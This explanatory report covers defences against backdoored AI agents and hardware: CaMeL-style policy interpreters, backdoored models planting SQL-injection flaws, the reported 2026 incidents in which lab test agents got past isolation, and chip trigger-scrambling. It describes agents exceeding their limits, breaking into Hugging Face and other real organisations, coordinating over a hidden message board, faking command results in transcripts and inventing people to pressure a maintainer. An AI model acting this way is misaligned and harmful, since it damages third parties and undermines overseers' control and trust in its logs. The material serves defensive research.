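Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. The policy for email might allow a message if the recipient is permitted to read the attachment, and otherwise require the user's approval. If Ana's email contained a planted address, the program would stop at its last line, because the owner of that address isn't permitted to read the invoice.

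Information can also leak through the choice of action. If a program emails Dev only when a secret figure is above $10,000, Dev can learn that the figure is above $10,000 even if the message is blank. In CaMeL's strict mode, everything the program does after checking the figure also inherits the figure's labels. This prevents the leak but blocks more legitimate work.

### What CaMeL achieved, and what came after

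AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks of this kind, contains 97 tasks, such as managing email, banking and booking travel, and 629 security tests. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The proof covers only what the policies cover, so a carelessly written policy can still allow a harmful action.

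*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as substantially more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences, with a fairly small drop in completed tasks. The first, tool filtering, gives the agent only the tools its task seems to need. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. The last two still depend on the model to ignore the attacker's instructions. This weakness is common. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 142 studies of AI-assisted programming and found that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement.

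Later designs apply the same idea by tracking the flow of information or by setting detailed limits on each tool. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with teams of agents, where an instruction hidden in a database can enter through one agent and spread to another. A company that uses CaMeL for each agent separately would presumably have to make sure the labels travel with the messages between them. Otherwise, the receiving agent might treat a message as a trusted request.

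### If the planning model has the backdoor

CaMeL's security argument assumes that the attacker controls the data and that the planning model is honest. A backdoored planner breaks this assumption, but the attacker still doesn't control the interpreter, so part of the protection should remain.

The invoice stays safe if its list of permitted readers comes from the file system. The planner can write a program that sends the invoice to the attacker, but the interpreter checks the list, and the attacker isn't on it. This check works the same way whether the bad program came from a hidden instruction or a backdoor.

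Rules about where a value came from are much weaker. A typical policy might allow a payment if the account number came from the user, and require confirmation if it came from an email. CaMeL treats constants in the plan as coming from the user, which is reasonable as long as the planner has read only the user's request and copies from it accurately. But a backdoored planner can write the attacker's account number into the plan, and the interpreter would label it as trusted and allow the payment.

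| Protection | With a backdoored planner | With a backdoored reader |
|---|---|---|
| Private files go only to permitted readers | Holds if the permissions come from outside the model | Holds |
| Payment details come from the user | Fails, since the planner can invent them | Holds, since the reader's answers keep their outside label |
| The program does what the user asked | Fails | Mostly holds, but wrong answers can steer it |
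| The final text is accurate | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A stricter interpreter could trust a constant only if it appears word for word in the user's request. The attacker's account number would fail this test, but so would many harmless constants, such as a file name the planner had tidied up or a date it had worked out from "next Friday". The user would have to confirm those. This might be tolerable for payments and deletions, where mistakes are serious.

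CaMeL also keeps some triggers from reaching the planner. In the Lazarus demonstration, the trigger was an error message from a server. CaMeL would normally give such a message to the reader, which has no terminal, and it hides the wording of any error that depends on outside data from the planner. But a trigger can also be in the user's request. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a repository name, which would let an attacker target one organisation. The planner has to read the request, so CaMeL does not protect against this kind of trigger.

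The Lazarus agent would be hard to run under CaMeL in any case. Someone who repairs a server runs a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, while a CaMeL planner writes its program without seeing the results. The terminal is also awkward to write policies for. A policy can easily check the recipient of an email, but a single command can do almost anything, and software can't always work out what it will do. A developer could replace the terminal with narrower tools, such as one that runs the tests and another that edits a file. This would make useful policies possible, but the agent could no longer do anything its designers hadn't foreseen.

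### Flawed code and bad advice

Limiting a coding agent's access cannot prevent harm it does through its assigned work, because the agent must be allowed to write code and can deliberately write bad code.

In 2024, Anthropic published an example from a backdoored model it had trained for research. The model had to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. It wrote a secure version when the context indicated that the year was 2023, but when the context indicated 2024, it wrote one that was open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets part of a user's message run as a database command. An attacker could then read or delete other people's data by sending a carefully worded message. The two versions looked very similar, and a reviewer who had never heard of SQL injection would have had no reason to prefer one over the other.

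Paxton-Fear's model, which also wrote flawed code, took about an hour to make. In *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, Schneier (2025) points to another model, BadSeek, which its creator trained over a weekend to put backdoors into some of the code it writes.

None of the barriers around the Lazarus agent would stop the model from putting flawed code in its finished work. The model doesn't need to contact an unknown server, open a forbidden file or use an extra key to do this. The code leaves the disposable machine with the rest of the work and causes damage later on the company's own servers, where it runs with the access the company gives its product.

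Suppose that at the hypothetical company above, a planted flaw has a 5% chance of reaching customers unnoticed and costs $200,000 if it does. The expected damage is $10,000 whether the agent has broad or narrow access. With broad access, an attacker would do more damage by stealing everything, which costs the company $1.5 million. With narrow access, the script does only $1,200 of damage on average, so the flaw becomes the better choice. An attacker who expects narrow access will therefore plant a backdoor that makes the agent write bad code. The company is still far better off than before, but tightening the network list further would help very little.

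Checking the work helps at that point. The company can run security tests, use software to scan the code for known kinds of flaw, and have an experienced programmer review it. A good scanner should catch a textbook SQL injection, but it is less likely to catch an error in the program's logic, such as a refund function that skips one check for one type of customer.

A second model can also review the code, as long as it doesn't come from the same altered weights and share the backdoor.

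Even if someone finds a planted flaw, it may not reveal the backdoor, because AI-written code has so many accidental flaws that the planted one would look like another mistake. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 applications built mainly by describing them to an AI system. More than 90% had at least one vulnerability.

Harmful advice is even harder to contain because the model needs no tools to give it. A backdoored model could recommend a weak encryption setting or a particular supplier, and the user would carry out the harmful action with their own permissions. CaMeL wasn't designed to prevent this either. It can stop the agent from sending a report to the wrong person, but it can't check whether the report is true.

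### The same backdoor in many places

Everyone who downloads the same altered weights gets the same backdoor. Papailiopoulos suggests a date as a possible trigger, such as the start of 2027. Every affected agent that was working and could see the date would then run the attacker's command on the same night.

If 10,000 companies each limited the damage to $10,000, the total would still be $100 million. The companies would also get no warning from each other, whereas with a rare trigger, the first victim might find the cause in its logs and alert the others before their agents encountered the trigger.

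Even without any defences, the attack wouldn't succeed everywhere. Each harness accepts commands only in its own format, which the model has to match exactly. Zeng and colleagues trained one backdoor to write its command in 15 formats and tested it on recorded tasks in three harnesses. It produced an exact match on 75% of triggered tasks in one harness, 40% in another whose format the training had left out, and 26% in the third, where most failures had the right command with the wrong punctuation around it. Such failures would reduce the number of victims, though an attacker could improve the success rate or target the most popular harness.

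A company that runs hundreds of agents faces the same problem internally. A network list that applies to each machine doesn't limit how many machines fail together. Using models from unrelated developers would help, as would an hourly cap on total deletions or payments across all agents. Both measures sometimes interfere with normal work, especially the cap during busy periods.

### Lost tasks, delay and approval fatigue

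CaMeL completes 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for the unprotected system, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks that system could do. Most AgentDojo tasks resemble office work. The loss would probably be larger for debugging, where the agent has to react to what it finds. Ordinary restrictions on files and networks should interfere less, but someone has to work out what access each agent needs, and will sometimes get it wrong.

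If an agent's permissions leave out something its task needs, the task is delayed until someone approves the addition. Suppose a company's agents do 200 tasks a week, 5% of them need a network destination that isn't on the allowed list, and an administrator takes four hours to approve each one. The agents then spend 40 hours a week waiting. This may not matter for jobs that run overnight, but a developer who is waiting for the result will be tempted to ask for unrestricted access.

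Approving an agent's commands requires people's attention. If an agent issues 300 commands a day and a person spends ten seconds on each, that person spends 50 minutes a day checking them. If one command in a million is malicious, they will see one about every nine years, and by then they probably won't be reading carefully. A reviewer who misses half of the malicious commands lets through ten times as many as one who misses 5%, yet both may feel that they are doing the job properly.

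Companies have responded to this burden partly by having people give approval later. Jha and colleagues distinguish agents that ask about individual commands or risky steps from more autonomous agents that need approval only for the finished result. The more autonomous agents require far fewer decisions from people, but a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has looked at it.

Technical limits can reduce how often a coding agent needs human approval. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft recommends sandboxes, restricted outbound traffic and human approval for high-impact actions. If an agent runs on a disposable machine that can reach only a short list of network addresses, it can delete files and install packages without asking, because the company can start again with a new machine. The agent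 then needs approval only for irreversible actions outside the machine. If there are three such requests a day, a person can review them in six minutes, spending two minutes on each.

Limiting a coding agent's permissions also reduces the damage from prompt injection and from mistakes by agents without backdoors, both of which are already common. A company therefore doesn't have to justify the cost by the threat of backdoors alone. Kevin Kirkwood, the head of security at Exabeam, told ITPro that the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence". A company might reasonably hesitate to pay much for protection against Lazarus alone, since Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use it in a real attack.

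## Failures of isolation at AI laboratories in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each discovered that agents had attacked outside organisations during security tests. Nobody has linked these attacks to a backdoor. The agents exceeded their instructions while trying to complete their tests. But a backdoored agent would face the same kinds of barrier, so the incidents are evidence of how well isolation holds when a capable agent works against it.

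### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an internal research model trained to be very persistent. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. Each agent ran in its own container, which was meant to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. It could install software only from an internal package server. According to its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to know what the models could do without them.

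The agents shared the package server, and many used the same credential. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the server. By May 26, some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed both problems around then. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

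On July 4, the agents' traffic made the server unavailable, and responders then found that someone had gained administrator rights on it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running early on July 6. Evaluations resumed on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again, through a flaw the repair hadn't covered.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, to study what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. About 1,200 of them found a new message board on the rebuilt server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 joined an attack on the model hub Hugging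 Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. By OpenAI's count, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out the secret strings without breaking into anything, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the strings were obtained, so the agents could have submitted them and passed.

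They got in by using credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the web and by exploiting flaws in the site's own systems. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours.

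### Eight days to an alarm

OpenAI didn't stop the attack. Most of the agents coordinating it shut down together early on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC on July 19, eight days after the first breach of Hugging Face. The alarm was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not the Hugging Face breach. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

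On July 20, the company connected the two attacks. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by July 23, but then found one more version still in use, which it shut down on July 29.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The outside investigation provides little evidence about this, because OpenAI limited it to June 26 to July 13 and excluded the company's own response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out how narrow the period was.

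Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They warn that the copies made errors and that they might not have noticed if the copies had lied. They also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had faked the recorded result of a command, always in small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

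### Anthropic and AISI

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the company's models broke into a total of three real organisations. Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other. Both believed that the machines had no internet access, and the models were told this, but the connection was open. The models therefore mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

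In four of the runs, Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Each time, it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but the two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

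AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The agents didn't try to break out of the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems, so the incident didn't test that barrier.

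| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but reachable through a shared server | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Channel between agents | Internal package server | None reported | Public messages on GitHub |
| First noticed by | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | AISI's general security monitoring |
| Delay before the laboratory noticed | 8 days after the first breach | About three months for the earliest | Up to three days |
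| From alarm to stopping the runs | Five and a half hours before stopping began | Same day | Within an hour |

### What decided the damage

Anthropic's models needed only basic techniques, because nobody had closed the internet connection. A laboratory can easily catch this mistake by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before the test begins. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

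OpenAI's failure was harder to foresee. On July 9, its network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then went through the package server. An agent's blast radius therefore includes whatever it can reach through other services. A company should treat a coding agent without direct internet access as connected if it can send requests to a server that has access.

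The shared server also limited the benefit of deleting an agent's machine after each task, as one would with a single coding agent, because that removes only what the agent left on that machine. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used it to become administrators again. To prevent this, the company would also have had to clear the server and replace any key that had been on it.

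OpenAI could not restrict some of the most useful credentials in the attack. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Limits on the agents' own keys would not have affected these, so the network boundary was the only barrier between the agents and other people's accounts.

The response time depended largely on whether someone was willing to stop the work. AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of their alert. OpenAI's staff received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and let the run continue. Stopping it might not have been enough, since agents in other runs also knew about the message board, but it would probably have led someone to ask why separate agents were talking to one another. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled incidents hadn't understood the board's significance even after the outage in July.

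### How often isolation holds

The rate in Anthropic's review was 6 runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's was 10 in 122, or 8%, nearly 2,000 times as high. The difference probably comes more from the tests than from the models, since both laboratories tested Mythos 5. AISI's agents all had internet access and a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to think that no permitted solution existed.

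Neither figure is a failure rate for isolation. AISI's boundary was open by design, and Anthropic reviewed runs in which the model could have got online, so neither laboratory was counting attempts to cross a closed boundary. Estimating the failure rate would also require knowing how many agents tried to get out and couldn't. OpenAI's timeline includes a few blocked attempts, but because other agents later succeeded. When isolation works, there is usually no incident to investigate. Some failures also go unnoticed, as Anthropic's did until it had a reason to look.

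The agents in these tests were also more dangerous than ordinary ones in some ways, because their task was to attack software and their usual safeguards were off. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for customers. This result is less reassuring about backdoored agents than about ordinary ones, because an attacker can train a backdoor to override such instructions.

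A backdoored agent could in some ways be harder to stop than the ExploitGym agents, which wrote out their plans in their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the monitor it now uses to read this text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. A backdoored agent might write nothing suspicious before it acts, and the text can mislead even without a backdoor. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that it doesn't always accurately reflect a model's goals.

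### Why many copies fail together

It is tempting to estimate the risk from 1,000 agents by taking the risk from one and multiplying by 1,000. This can give the right average, but it is a poor guide to the worst case. Suppose a company runs $n$ copies of an agent, and each has a probability $p$ of joining an attack on a given day. If the correlation between any two copies is $\rho$, the number that join has a standard deviation of

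$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}.$$

If each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of going rogue on a given day, an average of 10 will do so each day, whatever the correlation between them. If the copies are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, and a security team that can handle 20 rogue agents will almost always cope. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 32. If the copies always act alike, all 1,000 go rogue on 1% of days and none do on the rest.

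The Hugging Face attack looked much more like the last case. Only about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part when one of them reported that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Participation then rose quickly that day. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined.

Nearly all of these agents had the same weights, many had impossible tasks, and they shared a mistaken belief about the scorer. They could also use each other's discoveries. One agent found the 14 credentials and posted them for the rest. Damage can therefore grow faster than the number of agents. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent couldn't have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that helped the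 others, but they can't be sure how much of the coordination was useful.

The transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators came mainly from a search for agents that had used the board, so they don't show how the tens of thousands of others behaved. Separate package servers would still probably have made the attack much smaller, because each agent would have had to find the credentials and the flaws for itself. Separation would also help against a backdoor, because one copy that encounters the trigger could pass it through a shared channel and activate all the rest.

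Even agents built on different developers' models may not fail independently. In AISI's tests, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. OpenAI reports that, in the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view.

### What the laboratories changed, and the cost

OpenAI removed the package server from the research environment and initially cut off outbound network access for every workload there. It now requires high-risk agents to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, so that one flaw shouldn't be enough for an agent to get out. It is also building tools that can stop every run of a given type at once. Its monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is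 false, they are expected to pause the run. That would be much faster than the response on July 19, if the monitors detect the problem.

These changes took time away from research. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on July 25. In a later post, it said that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. The investigation was also expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days at OpenAI's offices for the outside review alone. OpenAI's own response involved teams from across the company, lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike.

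Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began its review, and has promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, also mentions organisational changes and a temporary halt in training, but gives no details.

AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It will now require a reason for every decision to grant internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Tighter limits may make the tests less informative, since a real attacker would have internet access. AISI hopes to avoid this by allowing only the connections that a test needs.

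A rule that pauses work whenever staff are unsure will also produce false alarms. Suppose a pause leaves 10,000 processors idle, at an invented price of $2 an hour each. An hour's pause would cost $20,000, and one such false alarm every day would cost $7.3 million a year, about as much as leaving the same processors idle for two weeks after a serious incident. A laboratory could give idle processors other work, but a team reluctant to spend $20,000 on a doubtful alarm will probably ignore some real ones.

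## Keeping triggers from reaching hardware backdoors

Isolation and tight permissions limit the damage after a backdoor activates. A defender can also try to prevent activation by altering the suspect component's inputs so that the trigger never arrives intact. This idea comes from chip design, and *Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (Waksman and Sethumadhavan, 2011) gave the first full statement of it.

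A chip consists of many units, such as memory controllers and decoders, and the chipmaker often buys their designs from other companies. A dishonest engineer at any of these companies can add a few malicious lines to a design, and the full chip design is too large for anyone to check completely. The chipmaker tests each unit, typically for a few million clock cycles. Testers would notice a backdoor that acted during the tests, so it has to stay dormant until a signal triggers it. Waksman and Sethumadhavan assume that this signal is digital and must enter through the unit's inputs.

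They identify three kinds of trigger:

- **Elapsed time.** A hidden counter sets off the backdoor after, say, a billion cycles. The attacker needs no access to the machine, and testing can't rule out a counter that runs for longer than the tests.
- **A single special value.** The memory address 0xdecafbad could be a password, for example. Someone has to run code on the machine to send it.
- **A sequence of events.** The same address could arrive one digit at a time over eight inputs, or the trigger could be an odd series of reads and writes.

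The list was checked against the entries in a competition for building hardware backdoors, and it covered all 19 digital attacks. Eleven used a single value as the trigger, five used a sequence and three used a timer.

### Power resets

To stop a timer from triggering a backdoor, a small trusted circuit on the chip cuts the power to each untrusted unit before the unit runs longer than it did in testing. If testers ran a unit for $2^{20}$ cycles (about a million) without trouble, the circuit switches it off and on again at least once every $2^{20}$ cycles. This wipes the unit's registers, including any hidden counter, so the count can never pass the point reached in testing. The processor saves its place in the program before each reset and resumes from there.

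Main memory stays on during resets, so a backdoor might store its count there. But it would have to make an improper write before the first reset, which the testers would have seen. Flash memory hidden inside the unit is a bigger problem because it keeps its contents without power. Waksman and Sethumadhavan suggest switching the unit on and off until any flash wears out, or opening a few sample chips to look for it.

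### Scrambling a value

To stop a single special value from reaching the backdoor, a trusted circuit scrambles data on its way into the unit and unscrambles it on the way out. The simplest method is XOR, which flips each data bit where a random key has a 1.

Suppose the trigger is 1011 and the attacker sends it. With the key 0110, the unit receives

$$1011 \oplus 0110 = 1101,$$

which isn't the trigger. If the unit only stores or moves data, it later returns 1101, and applying the same key again gives back 1011. There are 16 possible keys, and only 0000 lets the trigger through, so the attacker succeeds one time in 16.

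Sending a different value doesn't help. For an $n$-bit trigger $t$, an input $x$ and a random key $r$, the chance that the unit receives the trigger is

$$P(x \oplus r = t) = P(r = x \oplus t) = 2^{-n}.$$

For a 32-bit trigger, that is about one in 4.3 billion.

An attacker could make the backdoor easier to trigger by having it respond to many values, but testers would then be more likely to trigger it too. If 1% of scrambled inputs activate it, the chance that it stays hidden through 10,000 random tests is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or less than $10^{-43}$.

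Scrambling's weak point is a trigger that is too rare for tests to find but common enough to occur by chance on a busy chip. If a unit handles a billion values a second, each scrambled with a fresh key, a 32-bit trigger will turn up about every four seconds, even without an attacker. Scrambling would then turn a targeted backdoor into a random fault. Running the scrambled unit at full speed for a minute would almost certainly reveal the fault, but a test of a few million cycles would almost certainly miss it. With a 64-bit trigger, the average wait for a chance match is nearly 600 years.

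### Units that compute on their data

Scrambling data with XOR doesn't work when the unit has to do arithmetic, because the owner usually can't recover the right answer from the result. Some operations allow a different kind of scrambling. Suppose an untrusted unit squares numbers, and the owner wants the square of 7 without revealing the 7. A trusted circuit multiplies 7 by a random number, say 3, and sends 21 to the unit. The unit returns 441, and the circuit divides it by 9, the square of 3, to get 49.

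The same trick works for RSA encryption, because $\text{RSA}(xy) = \text{RSA}(x)\,\text{RSA}(y)$. The trusted circuit sends the product $xy$ and the random number $y$ as separate requests, then divides the first answer by the second to get $\text{RSA}(x)$. It has to shuffle its requests, because otherwise the unit could divide one input by the next and recover $x$.

Most operations lack such a property. Waksman and Sethumadhavan examined the design of OpenSPARC T2, a processor whose source code is public, and found that eight of the eleven main modules in each core could use simple scrambling. The other three, the decoder, the execution unit, and the floating-point and graphics unit, compute on their data. The fallback for these is to have several designers build the same unit independently and to compare the units' results on every cycle, which takes a lot of extra space and power.

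Control inputs, which tell a unit what to do, can't be scrambled either. In the OpenSPARC core, each has at most 262,144 combinations, few enough to test them all.

### Breaking up a sequence

A sequence trigger might be fifty reads and writes in a particular order. The memory controller's trusted wrapper can swap some of them at random when the order doesn't affect the program. When the order matters, the wrapper can insert dummy reads and throw away the results.

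The attacker can design the backdoor to tolerate dummies, but then more sequences will activate it. Waksman and Sethumadhavan give the example of a 21-step trigger that still works with one dummy in any of 22 places. They say that testers who try $2^{20}$ random sequences have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of missing it. This seems too optimistic. If 22 of $2^{21}$ equally likely sequences activate the backdoor, the chance of missing all of them is

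$$\left(1 - \frac{22}{2^{21}}\right)^{2^{20}} \approx e^{-11},$$

or about one in 60,000. That is still good odds for the testers, and the odds improve as the wrapper adds more dummies.

### The cost

Waksman and Sethumadhavan simulated all three defences together on seven standard benchmark programs. The programs ran just under 0.9% slower on average, and the largest slowdown in any test was about 3.4%. Most of the slowdown came from allowing one extra cycle to scramble each access to the data cache. Resets every 10 million cycles caused almost no slowdown. A chip tested for only a million cycles needs resets ten times as often, which slows programs by about 0.3%.

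These speeds are simulated and don't account for the space and power that duplicate units need. Nobody had yet built the defences into a real chip.

Scrambling can add far more overhead when the data has to stay scrambled during the computation. *On the Difficulty of Inserting Trojans in Reversible Computing Architectures* (Cui, Saeed and colleagues, 2017) studies reversible circuits, which are used in quantum computing and produce each output from exactly one input. These circuits often have spare inputs that the designer holds at chosen values. With $c$ spare inputs, only one in $2^c$ of the possible input patterns occurs in normal use. A foundry that inserts a backdoor without knowing these values may therefore pick a trigger that can never occur. Across 29 small circuits, this had an 85.8% chance of disabling a backdoor with a single trigger pattern, and adding one more spare input raised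 the chance to 92.9%.

The extra input roughly tripled the average number of gates. Randomly varying the secret values with each input pattern, which makes them harder to guess, multiplied the number by about 26. Cui and colleagues attributed some of the increase to immature design software.

### Attacks and replies

None of these defences requires anyone to recognise the malicious circuit, which matters because such circuits can escape detection. In *Defeating UCI*, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues (2011) built malicious circuits that evaded a scanner designed to flag parts of a chip that go unused in testing.

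Waksman and Sethumadhavan point out a gap in their own defense. A circuit with a source of true randomness could go off by chance at any moment, and resets don't affect it because it doesn't have to remember how long it has been running. They thought such a backdoor might be of little use, since the attacker couldn't choose when it activates. Other researchers have since designed timers with a random component. They report that these timers give the attacker surprisingly fine control over the timing, and that detecting or disabling them is impractical with the countermeasures they knew of.

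Trippel, Shin and colleagues returned to detection in *Bomberman*, but only for timers. Their tool looks for circuits that behave like timers, however the attacker built them, which at least narrows the search to one kind of trigger.

The defences also don't cover analogue triggers, such as a change in temperature, and they have trouble with large closed designs. Waksman and Sethumadhavan give the example of graphics processors (GPUs), which most AI models run on. A GPU may have many small control inputs that together form a password, and a buyer who can't see the design doesn't know which combinations to test.

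### When the GPU is the trigger

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the backdoor is in the model and the chip is unmodified. Running the model on a particular type of GPU triggers the backdoor, through the same rounding differences that make training runs hard to replay. For one calculation whose exact answer is 1, an A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905.

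The attacker picks an image and adjusts the classifier until the image lies almost exactly on the boundary between the right label and a wrong one, then reorders some weights and flips five bits at a time until rounding differences alone give the image different labels on the two GPUs. A company could see the wrong label in production, rerun the image on a development machine, and get the right one.

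Möller and colleagues tried this on three image classifiers and five GPU set-ups. It worked more than 94% of the time in nearly every pairing of classifier and set-up, and the models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. But each backdoor covers only a few images, and the success rate fell below half with more than four.

They then changed the conditions under which the backdoored models ran:

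| Change | Backdoors that still worked |
|---|---|
| Input noise up to about 1,000 ULPs | Most |
| Larger noise | Rapidly fewer |
| Different batch sizes | Near 100%, about 50%, about 20% or near 0%, depending on the case |
| Lower precision for some calculations | About 25%, 20% and 10% for the three classifiers |
| One step of fine-tuning on clean images | 6.0%, 0.3% and 0% |

A ULP is the smallest change in a stored number. 1,000 ULPs come to about 0.0001 for a pixel value near 1, while one brightness step in an ordinary image is about 0.004. Noise well above the threshold would therefore be invisible and should do little harm to most predictions. The attacker can do little to counter this, because the image has to stay close enough to the boundary for rounding to matter.

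Batch size is the number of inputs that the GPU processes together, and changing it changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers. This disabled the backdoor in some deployments but had no effect in others, so a company couldn't rely on it. Möller and colleagues instead recommend fine-tuning, which changes the model rather than its inputs.

The test for a working backdoor was whether the two GPUs disagreed. But noise can also push the image to the wrong side of the boundary on both GPUs, which would count as a success for the defence even though both answers are wrong.

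Making the GPUs produce exactly the same results would remove the trigger. The attack failed completely when an ordinary A100 and a partitioned one produced bit-identical results. Software like Gensyn's RepOps should have the same effect across other hardware, but it could slow the model considerably.

### HAMLOCK

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that is partly in the model and partly in the chip, where neither part does any harm alone. In its scenario, a company sends an image classifier to an outside manufacturer, which puts it on a custom low-power chip. The manufacturer alters up to three neurons so that a small patch in an image makes their values unusually high. It also adds two tiny circuits to the chip. One monitors the sign or rough size of those values, and when they are high, the other adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen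 label.

The altered models gave the attacker's label on at most 0.6% of images with the patch when run without the malicious chip. With the chip, the one-neuron version gave that label every time and the three-neuron version 93% to 100% of the time. The scanners Neural Cleanse and MNTD found nothing in the models, since the models behave normally without the chip. Standard design software estimates that the circuits take up at most 0.1% of the chip. They increase power use by up to 3.4% in the smallest design and by no more than 0.05% in the others.

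Resetting the chip's power between images can't stop the basic attack, because the chip receives the patch and gives the wrong answer while processing a single image. Amgain and colleagues also propose a version that waits for a set number of images, or until a car has driven a certain distance. Resets would erase an ordinary counter, but a car's chip presumably loses power whenever the car is parked, so a counter meant to last for months would already have to survive power loss. The manufacturer also builds the chip and could leave the counter out of the reset.

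XOR scrambling could protect numbers moving through the chip's memory, but the arithmetic circuits must operate on the real values, so the trigger appears in those circuits.

Reordering looks more promising. An owner can shuffle the neurons in a layer and rearrange the next layer's weights to match, and the network will give the same answers apart from rounding. Möller and colleagues used this method to plant their backdoors. If a layer has 512 neurons, a circuit that monitors one fixed position has a 1 in 512 chance of monitoring the right neuron. The chance that three circuits in three such layers all do so is 1 in 134 million. Amgain and colleagues didn't test this defense. The manufacturer's software decides which circuit handles which neuron, so the shuffle would have to happen where that software can't track it.

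A defender could also disturb the image. The faint noise that defeats the GPU attack probably wouldn't be enough, because the attacker deliberately made the patch's effect large. Blurring or covering parts of the image might destroy a 3-by-3-pixel patch, but the attacker could use a larger one.

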